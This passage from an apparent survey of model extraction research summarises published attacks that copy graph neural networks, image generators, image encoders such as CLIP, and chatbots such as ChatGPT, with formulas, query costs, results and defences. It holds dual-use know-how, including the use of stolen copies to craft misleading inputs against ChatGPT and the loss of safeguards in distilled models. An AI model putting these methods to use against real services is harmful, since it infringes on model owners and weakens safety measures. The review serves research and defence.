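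The attacker with only a shadow graph never queries the victim and instead trains a model on the shadow graph's correct labels. The model agrees with the victim because both have learned the same task. Adding the victim's answers raised fidelity by at most about two percentage points, so most of the agreement in the last three rows is not evidence of copying. Enlarging the shadow graph improved accuracy, but fidelity levelled off.

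### Victims that accept new graphs

Shen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, considered it unrealistic for an attacker to access the victim's training graph. Their attacker queries the victim model with nodes from a different graph, along with the links around them. The two graphs still come from the same dataset, for example as separate samples of one social network.

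For each node, the victim model returns either class probabilities, an embedding of 64 to 256 numbers, or a point on a two-dimensional map. Services draw these maps with t-SNE, which places nodes with similar embeddings close together so that people can inspect them.

An attacker who has no links first connects each node to the 24 others with the most similar features. An algorithm called IDGL then revises these links while training a classifier, favouring links that improve the classifier's predictions and keep the graph sparse. The attacker does this on their own computer before querying the victim model. On the Citeseer dataset, when the victim model returned embeddings, the final substitute was 87.9% accurate with the revised links, 73.7% with the initial ones and 41.1% with random links.

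The attacker trains the substitute in two stages. First, a graph network learns to reproduce the victim's outputs, which the attacker treats as lists of numbers whether they are probabilities, embeddings or map positions. The attacker then freezes this network and trains a small classifier on its outputs, using the correct labels of the query nodes.

These are the results when the victim was a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and the substitute had a different design, GraphSAGE:

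| Dataset | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy, from probabilities | Fidelity, from probabilities | Fidelity, from probabilities without links | Fidelity, from embeddings | Fidelity, from map positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP (citations) | 83.8% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 83.5% | 69.0% |
| Pubmed (citations) | 90.5% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 89.7% | 90.5% | 73.3% |
| Citeseer (citations) | 91.0% | 86.6% | 88.7% | 89.6% | 89.8% | 66.7% |
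| Physics (co-authors) | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 81.7% |
| ACM (papers sharing an author) | 93.5% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 93.4% | 88.8% | 90.3% |
| Amazon Photo (products bought together) | 95.3% | 92.5% | 93.1% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 72.4% |

The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker lacked the real links, and the revised links sometimes worked better than the real ones. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because real graphs contain noisy or incomplete links.

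These results look stronger than they are because the attacker had correct labels. The query graph held 30% of each dataset's nodes, while the victim had trained on only 20%, so the attacker could have trained a good classifier without the victim. The labels may also explain why adding random noise to the embeddings barely reduced the substitute's accuracy.

In *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) report that their attack achieved higher fidelity than an earlier one while using fewer queries. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same node.

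*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) attacks models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, which Shen and colleagues did not do. The victim model explains its predictions, and these explanations helped most when the attacker could make few queries. The copies got worse as the attacker's molecules became less like the victim's.

### Inventing the whole graph

*Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the generator-based attacks on image classifiers to graph neural networks that return only labels. One part of the generator turns random numbers into node features. Another creates the links, either by connecting nodes whose features are similar enough or by learning a separate value for every possible link.

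Zhuang and colleagues tried three ways of training the generator. The first estimates the victim's gradient from extra queries, after softening the victim's labels into probabilities. The second uses only the substitute's gradient. The third uses two substitutes, as *DisGUIDE* does. The attack used 100 queries, but each was a whole graph and returned a label for every node in it, so this number can't be compared with budgets that count nodes. They also attacked link prediction, where the victim predicts whether two nodes should have a link.

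Later tests of data-free attacks gave mixed results. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve attacks on ten public graphs and found data-free versions competitive on most of the graphs. On a graph of computer products that Amazon customers bought together, however, the version with two substitutes reached 82.1% fidelity at the largest budget, while a simpler label-only version reached 28.4%. In *Dagger*, Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026) found that the original data-free attack collapsed in their tests, and they gave it real nodes to query instead.

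*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) examines attacks on victim models trained on graphs from many fields, including attacks that query the victim with unrelated public graphs.

### A hundred queries

In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has plenty of unlabelled nodes but can make only a few queries, which return only labels. They split the substitute model into an encoder, which turns nodes into embeddings, and a small classifier on top. The attacker obtains the encoder without querying the victim model.

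For inductive victims, an encoder with random weights is often good enough, because mixing each node's features with its neighbours' is already informative. On a graph of Reddit posts, earlier researchers had reached 93.3% accuracy with a random encoder and 94.0% with a trained one. The gap was much larger on Cora in the transductive setting, with 69.3% for a random encoder and 82.3% for a trained one. In that setting, the attacker trains the encoder on the unlabelled graph.

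The attacker then groups the embeddings into one cluster per available query and queries one node near the centre of each. On the Physics graph, this gave 91% accuracy with 100 queries, while the best earlier method needed about 5,000. The attack produces a working classifier from only 100 of the victim's labels, but on a task with five classes, an expert could plausibly supply that many by hand.

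### When the victim sees only the attacker's nodes

Song and colleagues argue that the way researchers ran the queries inflated many earlier results. In the published code for most of these attacks, the victim model used the full graph to answer queries, even where the paper described an attacker with access to only part of it. The labels therefore reflected links the attacker was not supposed to have.

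In their own setup, the attacker can query 5% of the nodes, and the victim model receives only the links among those nodes. On the Cora citation network, this leaves 135 papers. The average paper has 3.9 neighbours, of which about 0.2 will be in the sample, so most papers have no links. The victim's predictions also get worse, and one type of victim never predicted one of the seven labels.

Dagger's substitute copes with isolated nodes by first computing a representation $H^{(0)}$ from each node's own features, and only then spreading it along the links:

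$$H^{(k)} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A} H^{(k-1)} + \alpha H^{(0)}.$$

The share $\alpha$ keeps part of the node's own representation at every step. The attacker also creates extra training examples by blending the representations of nodes with different labels. Finally, the attacker freezes all layers except the last and retrains that layer, repeating examples with rare labels so that common labels don't dominate.

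For a graph convolutional network trained on Cora, Song and colleagues report:

| Attack | Queries | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries from a random synthetic graph | 135 | 26.6% | 27.3% |
| CEGA | 133 | 28.7% | 28.4% |
| Data-free method, given real nodes | 135 | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| DeFazio and Ramesh's method | 315 | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| Wu and colleagues' method, features and nearby links | 686 | 61.5% | 64.3% |
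| Dagger | 135 | 71.8% | 73.7% |

A model that gave every paper the same label would get the scores in the first row, so the next two attacks learned almost nothing. *CEGA* (2025) chooses its queries in several rounds, and Song and colleagues ran it without the probabilities it normally uses to judge which nodes are uncertain. They also designed Dagger for these conditions, so the comparison favours it.

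### Benchmark graphs and real services

*GraphIP-Bench* reports more successful attacks than Song and colleagues found. With medium query budgets, the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the ten graphs, and CEGA needed the fewest queries on graphs where neighbouring nodes tend to share a label. The larger budgets explain part of the difference, and the data available to the victim model when it answers queries may explain more.

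The attacks work less well when neighbours tend to have different labels. On one such graph, the best attack that used real data reached 77% fidelity, while DeFazio and Ramesh's method reached 21.9%. *Model Extraction Without Graphs Structure* likewise finds that the success of an attacker without links depends mainly on how similar neighbours are.

These papers cite fraud detection and drug discovery as reasons to worry, but their node-classification experiments use public graphs, mostly of citations, co-authors and products bought together. The researchers trained the victim models themselves. None of these experiments involved copying a model through a live commercial service, as Tramèr and colleagues did with Amazon and BigML, and Wallace and colleagues did with Google's translator. A bank's model that answers queries only about accounts in the bank's own graph would be a harder target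 than an inductive model that accepts any graph a customer sends.

Defences from image classification transfer poorly to graphs. In *GraphIP-Bench*, adaptive misinformation left a Cora classifier only 41.0% accurate for honest users, compared with 79.6% when the service returned just the top labels. Watermarks were less reliable in copies of the model. On the Amazon computer products dataset, four watermarking methods identified the protected model every time, but in the copies, the most durable watermark produced the expected answers in 59.2% of checks, and another produced them in none.

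## 2021 onward: image generators and image encoders

Image generators produce no labels that could be used to compare a copy with its victim. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a random latent vector into a picture, and no picture is the right one for a given vector. The model learns a distribution during training, meaning how often each kind of picture appears, such as faces with beards or faces with both beards and glasses. A copy can match this distribution closely without ever producing the same picture as the original.

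### Measuring the distance between two sets of pictures

Researchers often compare generators by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. They run thousands of pictures from each source through Inception, a public image classifier, and record the 2,048 features it computes just before its output layer. They then summarise each set by its average features $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance is

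$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If one set has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the other has 5 and 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. A generator that always drew the same average face would match the mean but have no spread, so it would still score badly.

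The attacker can try to match either the images the victim generates or the images it was trained on. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models*, Hu and Pang (2021) call the copy's distance from the victim's outputs fidelity and its distance from the training data accuracy. Lower values are better because both are distances, whereas for classifiers higher values are usually better. The paper's first version, *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), swaps the two terms.

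### Copying a GAN from its pictures

In the basic attack, the attacker collects pictures generated by the victim model and trains a new GAN on them. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, and doesn't need to send queries if the owner has already published enough generated pictures. The distribution used to sample the latent vectors has little effect on the attack.

Hu and Pang attacked models of two designs, Progressive GAN and the generally weaker SNGAN, trained on about 203,000 celebrity faces or 126,000 churches. Each copy learned from 50,000 generated pictures:

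| Victim and pictures | Victim to training data | Substitute | Copy to victim | Copy to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, faces | 3.40 | Progressive GAN | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 3.40 | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| Progressive GAN, churches | 5.88 | Progressive GAN | 1.68 | 8.28 |
| SNGAN, faces | 7.60 | Progressive GAN | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| SNGAN, faces | 7.60 | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 |
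| SNGAN, churches | 12.72 | Progressive GAN | 2.21 | 14.56 |

Every copy was farther from the training data than its victim was, whereas copied text classifiers had sometimes outperformed their victims. Progressive GAN reached a distance of 3.40 when trained on real faces, but 9.57 when trained on faces generated by SNGAN. A better substitute therefore copies the victim more closely, including its faults.

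Hu and Pang sorted the face pictures into 30 groups by their features and found that the victim produced too many pictures of the common kinds and too few of the rare ones. The copies exaggerated both errors, which was one source of the loss.

More queries improve the copy only up to a point. Using 90,000 pictures instead of 50,000 reduced the best copy's distance from the real faces from 4.93 to 4.44, still above the victim model's 3.40. Hu and Pang estimate that 90,000 queries would cost $133.50, but they base this on the price of a Google service that analyses images instead of generating them.

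The attacker needs extra knowledge to get closer to the training data. In one version, the attacker has a tenth of the training pictures and the victim's discriminator. They use the discriminator to reject generated pictures that look unrealistic, train on the rest, and then add the real pictures. This improved the copies, but owners normally discard the discriminator after training and have no reason to publish it.

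Real pictures also help without the discriminator. With 30% of the training faces, the best copy came within 3.78 of the full set. But that 30% is about 60,000 real faces, more than the number of generated ones, and an attacker with that many could train a decent generator without a victim model.

A copied generator can also be a starting point for another task. Hu and Pang used 50,000 outputs from StyleGAN, a stronger model trained on three million bedroom pictures, to copy it. The copy's distance was 4.12 from the victim and 6.97 from the real bedrooms. They then trained the copy further on 168,000 classroom pictures and reached a distance of 16.47, compared with 20.34 for the same design trained from scratch. They didn't test a legitimately trained bedroom generator as a starting point, and it might have helped as much.

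Hu and Pang see little defence against an attacker who only wants to match the victim's outputs, beyond limiting how many pictures each customer gets. An owner can make the pictures less representative by replacing customers' latent vectors with points between them, or degrade the pictures with noise or compression. These measures increased the copies' distance from the training data, but customers receive the altered pictures too, and an attacker may be able to remove the noise. Hu and Pang later found, in *Ownership Infringement Detection for Generative Adversarial Networks against Model Stealing*, that earlier ways of proving ownership of a GAN failed on copies made by extraction. Their replacement, GAN-Guards, checks for characteristics that a victim and its copies share.

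### Image translation

Some generators start from a picture instead of random numbers. For example, an image translation model might turn a selfie into an anime character. Its owner usually can't collect matching pairs, because an artist would have to draw each person as an anime character. The owner instead trains on unpaired sets of selfies and anime faces, using methods such as CycleGAN, which also learns the reverse translation and checks that translating a picture there and back recovers the original.

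The attacker has an easier task because every query yields a matching pair, a photograph and its translation. Szyller, Duddu and colleagues (2021), in *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal*, could therefore train their substitutes almost as if they were training a classifier on labelled examples. For the two style tasks they used Pix2Pix, a method for paired images. It penalises differences between the substitute's picture and the victim's, and uses a discriminator to penalise pictures that look unrealistic. The attacker never sees the anime faces or paintings from which the victim learned its style.

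They tested the copies on pictures from outside both models' training sets. For style, the measure is FID. For enlarging small pictures, it is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the pixels are closer to those of the reference:

| Task | Queries | Victim against real target | Copy against real target | Copy against victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to Monet painting (FID) | 14,034 | 49.6 | 54.0 | 15.4 |
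| Selfie to anime (FID) | 162,770 | 56.1 | 69.4 | 19.7 |
| Fourfold enlargement (signal-to-noise) | 2,650 | 22.6 | 18.1 | 20.6 |

The selfie attack used 48 times as many photographs as the owner had selfies for training, although half would have been enough. Photographs of faces are easy to find, so the attack is practical for someone without the anime drawings. The enlargement attack makes less sense. Its copy had roughly 2.8 times the victim's squared pixel error, and anyone with sharp photographs can make training pairs by shrinking them, as the owner did.

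Szyller and colleagues also asked 125 people to rate the style pictures from 1 to 5. The anime translations averaged 3.11 for the victim and 3.08 for the copy. The Monet pictures averaged 3.20 and 2.91, a small but statistically significant difference. Szyller and colleagues still count the Monet models as equivalent because the difference fell within their preset margin of 0.3 standard deviations, or about half a point. The victims' scores were middling, which made them easier to match.

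The researchers rebuilt the public selfie-to-anime website's model from the data and architecture its makers had disclosed, without querying the site, whose terms forbid scraping. A follow-up, *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation* (2024), addresses differences between the attacker's pictures and the victim's, and includes attacks on real services. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* also lists a single-query attack on image translation models.

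### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, have replaced GANs in most text-to-image systems, but there is much less evidence about copying them. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of their safety, found a lack of research on extracting them and called the topic a promising direction. In principle, an attacker could collect prompts and the resulting pictures, then train a public diffusion model on the pairs. Judging the copy would be harder than with a face generator, because a text-to-image model has a different distribution of pictures for every prompt.

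Prompt stealing, the subject of *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), is another attack on diffusion models that is easy to confuse with model stealing. It tries to recover the prompt used to generate a picture. The prompt may be valuable to the person who wrote it, but an attacker who recovers it still needs the model to use it.

Other researchers recover training images. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted them from several systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the commercial Midjourney v4. Some of the extracted images were "template verbatims", which reproduce most of a training image but vary part of it. These appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training set.

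*MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovered hundreds of training images by steering generation with a classifier that estimates whether an image was in the training set. Such results matter for privacy and copyright, but a few hundred images are not nearly enough to rebuild the model that produced them.

### Copying an encoder

An image encoder returns an embedding, typically 512 to 2,048 numbers, which customers use as input to their own classifiers. Different embeddings can be equally useful. If an owner rotated every embedding in the same way, a customer could retrain a simple classifier and get the same results. Researchers therefore judge a stolen encoder mainly by downstream accuracy. They train one small classifier on the victim's embeddings and another on the copy's, then compare their accuracy.

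Owners often train encoders with contrastive learning, which needs no labels. They make two versions of each picture through random changes, such as cropping it or changing its colours. The encoder learns to give the two versions similar embeddings and different pictures dissimilar ones.

The simplest attack trains the substitute to reproduce the victim's embedding of each query. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, found that this worked poorly with few pictures, so they also altered the pictures. Querying the victim with every altered version would have been expensive. But a contrastively trained victim gives an altered picture nearly the same embedding as the original, so the attacker can reuse the original's answer. With $A(x)$ as a randomly altered version of $x$ and $d$ as the distance between embeddings, the substitute learns to minimise the average of

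$$d\big(V(x), S(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(V(x), S(A(x))\big).$$

They set $\lambda$ to 20, which puts most of the weight on the altered pictures. In one test, the victim had learned from the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, and a traffic-sign classifier built on it was 80.67% accurate. The attacker had 2,500 ImageNet photographs:

| How the attacker gets an encoder | Queries | Traffic-sign accuracy |
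|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training on the photographs, no victim | 0 | 71.40% |
| Matching embeddings of the original photographs | 2,500 | 51.50% |
| Also querying every altered version | 252,500 | 79.11% |
| Also matching altered versions to stored answers | 2,500 | 79.17% |

Simple matching did worse than training without the victim. The full attack beat training without the victim by about eight points, so the victim contributed less than the near-equal final accuracies suggest. The attacker's choices can even make the copy better than the victim. On house numbers, a copy of this victim reached 77.04%, compared with 59.63% for the victim, perhaps because the ImageNet photographs suited that task better. The copy was also a larger network.

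### Why it helps to push different images apart

StolenEncoder still handles each photograph separately. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, proposed an attack, Cont-Steal, that compares all the pictures in a batch. Let $S_i$ and $V_i$ be the substitute's and victim's embeddings of two altered versions of picture $i$, and let $s$ be their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The substitute minimises

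$$-\log \frac{e^{s(S_i, V_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(S_i, V_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{s(S_i, S_k)/\tau}}.$$

This loss is small only if $S_i$ is more similar to the victim's embedding of the same picture than to the victim's embeddings of other pictures. The last sum also pushes $S_i$ away from the substitute's own embeddings of other pictures. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss.

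A two-number embedding shows why this can work better than matching. Suppose the victim places a cat at (3, 1) and a dog at (3, −1), and the attacker has two imperfect copies to choose from. With $\tau = 0.1$, the losses are:

| | Cat | Dog | Squared error per picture | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | | |
| Copy A | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 | 1.30 |
| Copy B | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 | 0.01 |

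Copy A is closer to both targets, so it has the lower squared error. But it gives cats and dogs the same embedding, so no classifier built on it can tell them apart. Copy B has larger errors but keeps the difference that a customer needs. Squared error depends mostly on the largest part of the embedding, here the 3 that both animals share, while the contrastive loss depends on what distinguishes one picture from another. A substitute that could match every embedding exactly would not need the extra comparisons, but in practice every substitute has some errors, and the loss used in training determines where they occur.

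Sha and colleagues compared four attacks on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, measuring how often classifiers built on the copy and the victim agreed. The attacker queried with CIFAR-10 itself or with STL10, a different collection of photographs:

| Attack | Alters pictures | Pushes pictures apart | CIFAR-10 queries | STL10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | No | No | 78.5% | 49.9% |
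| StolenEncoder | Yes | No | 81.1% | 76.6% |
| InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss | No | Yes | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| Cont-Steal | Yes | Yes | 84.5% | 82.9% |

With unfamiliar photographs, either technique alone closed most of the gap, and pushing pictures apart closed slightly more of it. In another test, removing the last sum from Cont-Steal's loss cut agreement from 81.7% to 31.4%. The victim encoder in that test was trained by a different method, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other encoders.

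Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, found that the advantage depends on the victim and the number of queries. With 9,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 encoder, squared error and InfoNCE both gave copies with 75.5% downstream accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 79.0%. Against an encoder trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, InfoNCE was far ahead:

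| Encoder | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 91.9% | 90.3% | 71.5% |
| Squared error, 50,000 queries | 84.7% | 51.0% | 17.2% |
| InfoNCE, 50,000 queries | 88.5% | 65.2% | 35.1% |
| Squared error, 200,000 queries | 87.6% | 56.1% | 22.6% |
| InfoNCE, 200,000 queries | 90.5% | 79.0% | 53.4% |

These queries came from the victim's own training data, yet the best copy came close to the victim only on clothing, the easiest of the three tasks. It fell 18 points short on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 31 points short in a further test on house numbers.

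### Costs and defences

An embedding gives an attacker much more information than a label does. When Dziedzic and colleagues stole the CIFAR-10 encoder using its embeddings, their copy reached 75.5% downstream accuracy, compared with 66.9% when they could see only the labels from a classifier built on that encoder.

Sha and colleagues report that training a small CIFAR-10 encoder took 20 hours and cost $58.68, while stealing it took 37 minutes and cost $11.83, including $10 for 10,000 queries. But their published algorithm sends the victim encoder newly altered pictures on every pass through the data. Run as written, it would need 500,000 queries for 100 passes over 5,000 pictures, which would cost $500, far more than training from scratch. To avoid this, an attacker would have to store and reuse the answers, as StolenEncoder does.

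Owners who degrade the embeddings mostly harm their customers. Liu and colleagues rounded the CIFAR-10 encoder's embeddings to one decimal place, which lowered the accuracy of a customer's traffic-sign classifier from 80.67% to 72.87%. The accuracy of a classifier built on the stolen copy fell only from 79.43% to 77.05%. When they kept just the ten largest of the 512 numbers in each embedding, the customer's accuracy was 56.59% and the attacker's was 61.39%. The customer has to keep using the degraded embeddings, whereas the attacker uses them to train an encoder that averages out some of the damage and then returns full embeddings.

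Detection is also difficult, because a general-purpose encoder should accept any kind of picture. Watermarks have given mixed results. Sha and colleagues planted a hidden trigger that worked 99.8% of the time in the victim but 13.0% in a copy, close to the 9.5% in an unrelated model. Dziedzic and colleagues instead trained the victim so that its embeddings reveal whether a picture has been rotated by less or more than 180 degrees. Copies inherited this property well enough for a statistical test to identify them, because the property affects the embedding of every picture instead of a few secret ones. The test fails if an independently trained encoder happens to have the same property.

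### Commercial encoders and CLIP

Liu and colleagues also attacked an encoder that the company Clarifai sells access to. They paid $16 to send it 5,000 STL10 photographs. Using the service as intended to train and test classifiers for four tasks had cost them $931.60, because they had to pay for embeddings of about 291,000 pictures.

Their most ambitious target was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings share one space. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains that in a batch of $N$ captioned pictures, the $N$ matching pairs count as positive and the other $N^2 - N$ combinations as negative. Training therefore places a photograph of a dog near text that describes it.

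Liu and colleagues copied only the image encoder, using 113,000 STL10 photographs without captions, less than 0.03% of the number of pairs in CLIP's training data. The copy took 54 hours on one graphics card, while OpenAI had used 592 more powerful cards for 432 hours. Classifiers built on the victims and copies reached these accuracies:

| Task | Clarifai | Its copy | CLIP | Its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
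| Handwritten digits | 97.39% | 97.04% | 98.66% | 96.56% |
| Clothing | 89.57% | 88.15% | 90.37% | 84.75% |
| House numbers | 67.21% | 68.42% | 70.87% | 71.27% |
| Traffic signs | 61.00% | 58.16% | 80.46% | 74.50% |

Liu and colleagues attacked CLIP's image encoder, which is free to download, as a stand-in for the private encoders that companies might build later. Sha and colleagues also attacked it, again using STL10 photographs as queries. Agreement on CIFAR-10 rose from 55.0% with simple matching to 90.5% with Cont-Steal. When they queried it with pictures of clothing, Cont-Steal reached only 59.8%, so the variety of the queries matters even when each answer contains hundreds of numbers.

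None of these tests measures CLIP's unusual ability to relate pictures to text. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) lists among CLIP's uses editing pictures according to a written description and zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled examples. To classify a picture this way, a program compares its embedding with the text encoder's embeddings of the possible labels and picks the closest. A copied image encoder can do this with the original text encoder only if it produces the same embeddings as CLIP's image encoder. If the copy's embeddings were all rotated, a new classifier trained on them would still work, but the comparison with text would fail. High accuracy on traffic signs therefore does not show that the copy could replace CLIP in a larger system.

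A copy could still help someone attack such a system, because a picture altered to mislead the encoder may mislead everything that relies on its embeddings. The evidence for this is modest so far. Sha and colleagues used a stolen encoder to make adversarial examples that reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on the original encoder to 20.3%, but examples made with an unrelated network trained on house numbers reduced it to 24.6%.

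## 2023 onward: large language models

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT returns text, which gives an attacker much less information per query than an embedding of several hundred numbers. Attackers can still train a substitute on the text, as researchers did earlier with translation systems, and since 2023 they have been able to start from public models that already write fluently. Some services also returned the probabilities of individual words. In 2024, researchers used these to calculate some of the weights of OpenAI's models.

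### Alpaca and other imitations of ChatGPT

Developers usually build a chatbot by first pretraining a base model on a huge collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then fine-tune the model to follow instructions. In early 2023, a team at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on the outputs of an OpenAI model. Other groups soon used ChatGPT's answers to make similar models, including Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

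For a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the substitute learns to minimise

$$-\sum_j \log S(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

If the answer begins "Paris is", the substitute learns to give a high probability to "Paris" after the question, and then to "is" after "Paris". The attacker has label-only access at each position, seeing the token the victim model produced but not the probabilities of the alternatives.

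Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the claims about such copies in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered about 50,000 conversations users posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat platform Discord. All the data was already public, so they didn't have to query ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion parameters) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

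About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on exam questions, factual questions and programming tasks, the copies did no better than their base models and sometimes worse, even with more imitation data.

The copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Gudibande and colleagues used a second ChatGPT answer as a rough upper limit on similarity:

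| Comparison with ChatGPT's first answer | LLaMA | Copy, 20 million tokens | Copy, 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one. In one example, the copy's explanation of a machine-learning algorithm had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but was completely wrong.

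Imitating one narrow ability worked better. Starting from ten factual questions with answers, the researchers repeatedly showed ChatGPT five examples and asked for similar ones, until they had 6,000 more. They then compared copies trained on these with copies trained on the general conversations, using a factual test on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Base model | Before imitation | General conversations | 6,000 factual questions |
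|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the factual questions closed 7 points of an 11-point gap for the larger model. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the lower scores after training on general conversations to a mismatch between conversational data and the tests. Exact-match scoring may also have contributed, because the conversations train a model to write long replies.

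"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) argues that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which uses about a thousand times more text than the paper's imitation data. Using a larger base model improved the copies far more than training on more ChatGPT answers. The paper concludes that imitation could not cheaply close the gap to ChatGPT, but that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's behaviour.

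### Better base models and reasoning traces

Public base models have improved greatly since then. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* reports that later distilled models have matched or beaten private models on benchmarks, often with little training data.

Attackers can also train their models on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models write before an answer. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on traces from its own R1 model, which made them much better at mathematics. DeepSeek had access to the complete traces, but an outside attacker gets only what the provider shows.

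The 2023 finding that imitation does not improve problem-solving therefore no longer holds in general. The explanation for it has held up better, since these later copies started from base models much more capable than the first LLaMA.

A copied model can remain distinguishable from its teacher even when their answers are similar in meaning. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on answers from teachers in the same families. For Qwen, the semantic similarity score rose from 0.788 to 0.862. Another language model tried to pick out the teacher's answer from a pair, and its success rate was 15.8 percentage points above guessing before fine-tuning and 8.1 points above it afterwards. The remaining differences were clearest in style and formatting, technical questions, and slightly altered prompts.

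A copy is less certain to inherit the victim's safety behaviour. Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies produced less toxic text as they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, by contrast, Jahan and Sun (2025) found that a copy trained only on answers to harmless medical questions reproduced the victim's medical skill but not its safeguards.

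### Attacks on a single skill

In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's ability to answer questions about a given paragraph. They wrote a prompt template for the task, filled it with questions from the public SQuAD dataset, and fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, an improved version of BERT, on the answers. The queries cost $50. The copy gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. It matched SQuAD's own answers exactly 75% of the time and had an F1 score of 87 against them.

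This attack is of little use for getting a question-answering model, because anyone can train one on the human answers that come with SQuAD. The BERT model that Krishna and colleagues attacked was trained on such answers and scored 90.6 F1. A copy of ChatGPT is more useful for preparing other attacks. When Birch and colleagues optimised misleading inputs on their copy before sending them to ChatGPT, the inputs' success rate rose by 11%.

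When an attacker can make only a few queries, a substitute fine-tuned on the victim's exact words may memorise particular sentences instead of learning what makes an answer good. Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely, but they rely on human ratings that an attacker does not have. In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues present LoRD, a method designed to work without these ratings.

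The attacker gets one answer from the victim and has the substitute write two of its own. Training then moves the substitute towards the victim's answer, and the attacker checks how this changes the probabilities of the substitute's two answers. Suppose the probability of answer A rises from 1.0% to 1.5%, while that of answer B falls from 2.0% to 1.8%. Answer A becomes the preferred answer $y^+$ and answer B the rejected answer $y^-$, even though B is still more likely. With $y_V$ as the victim's answer, the substitute learns to reduce

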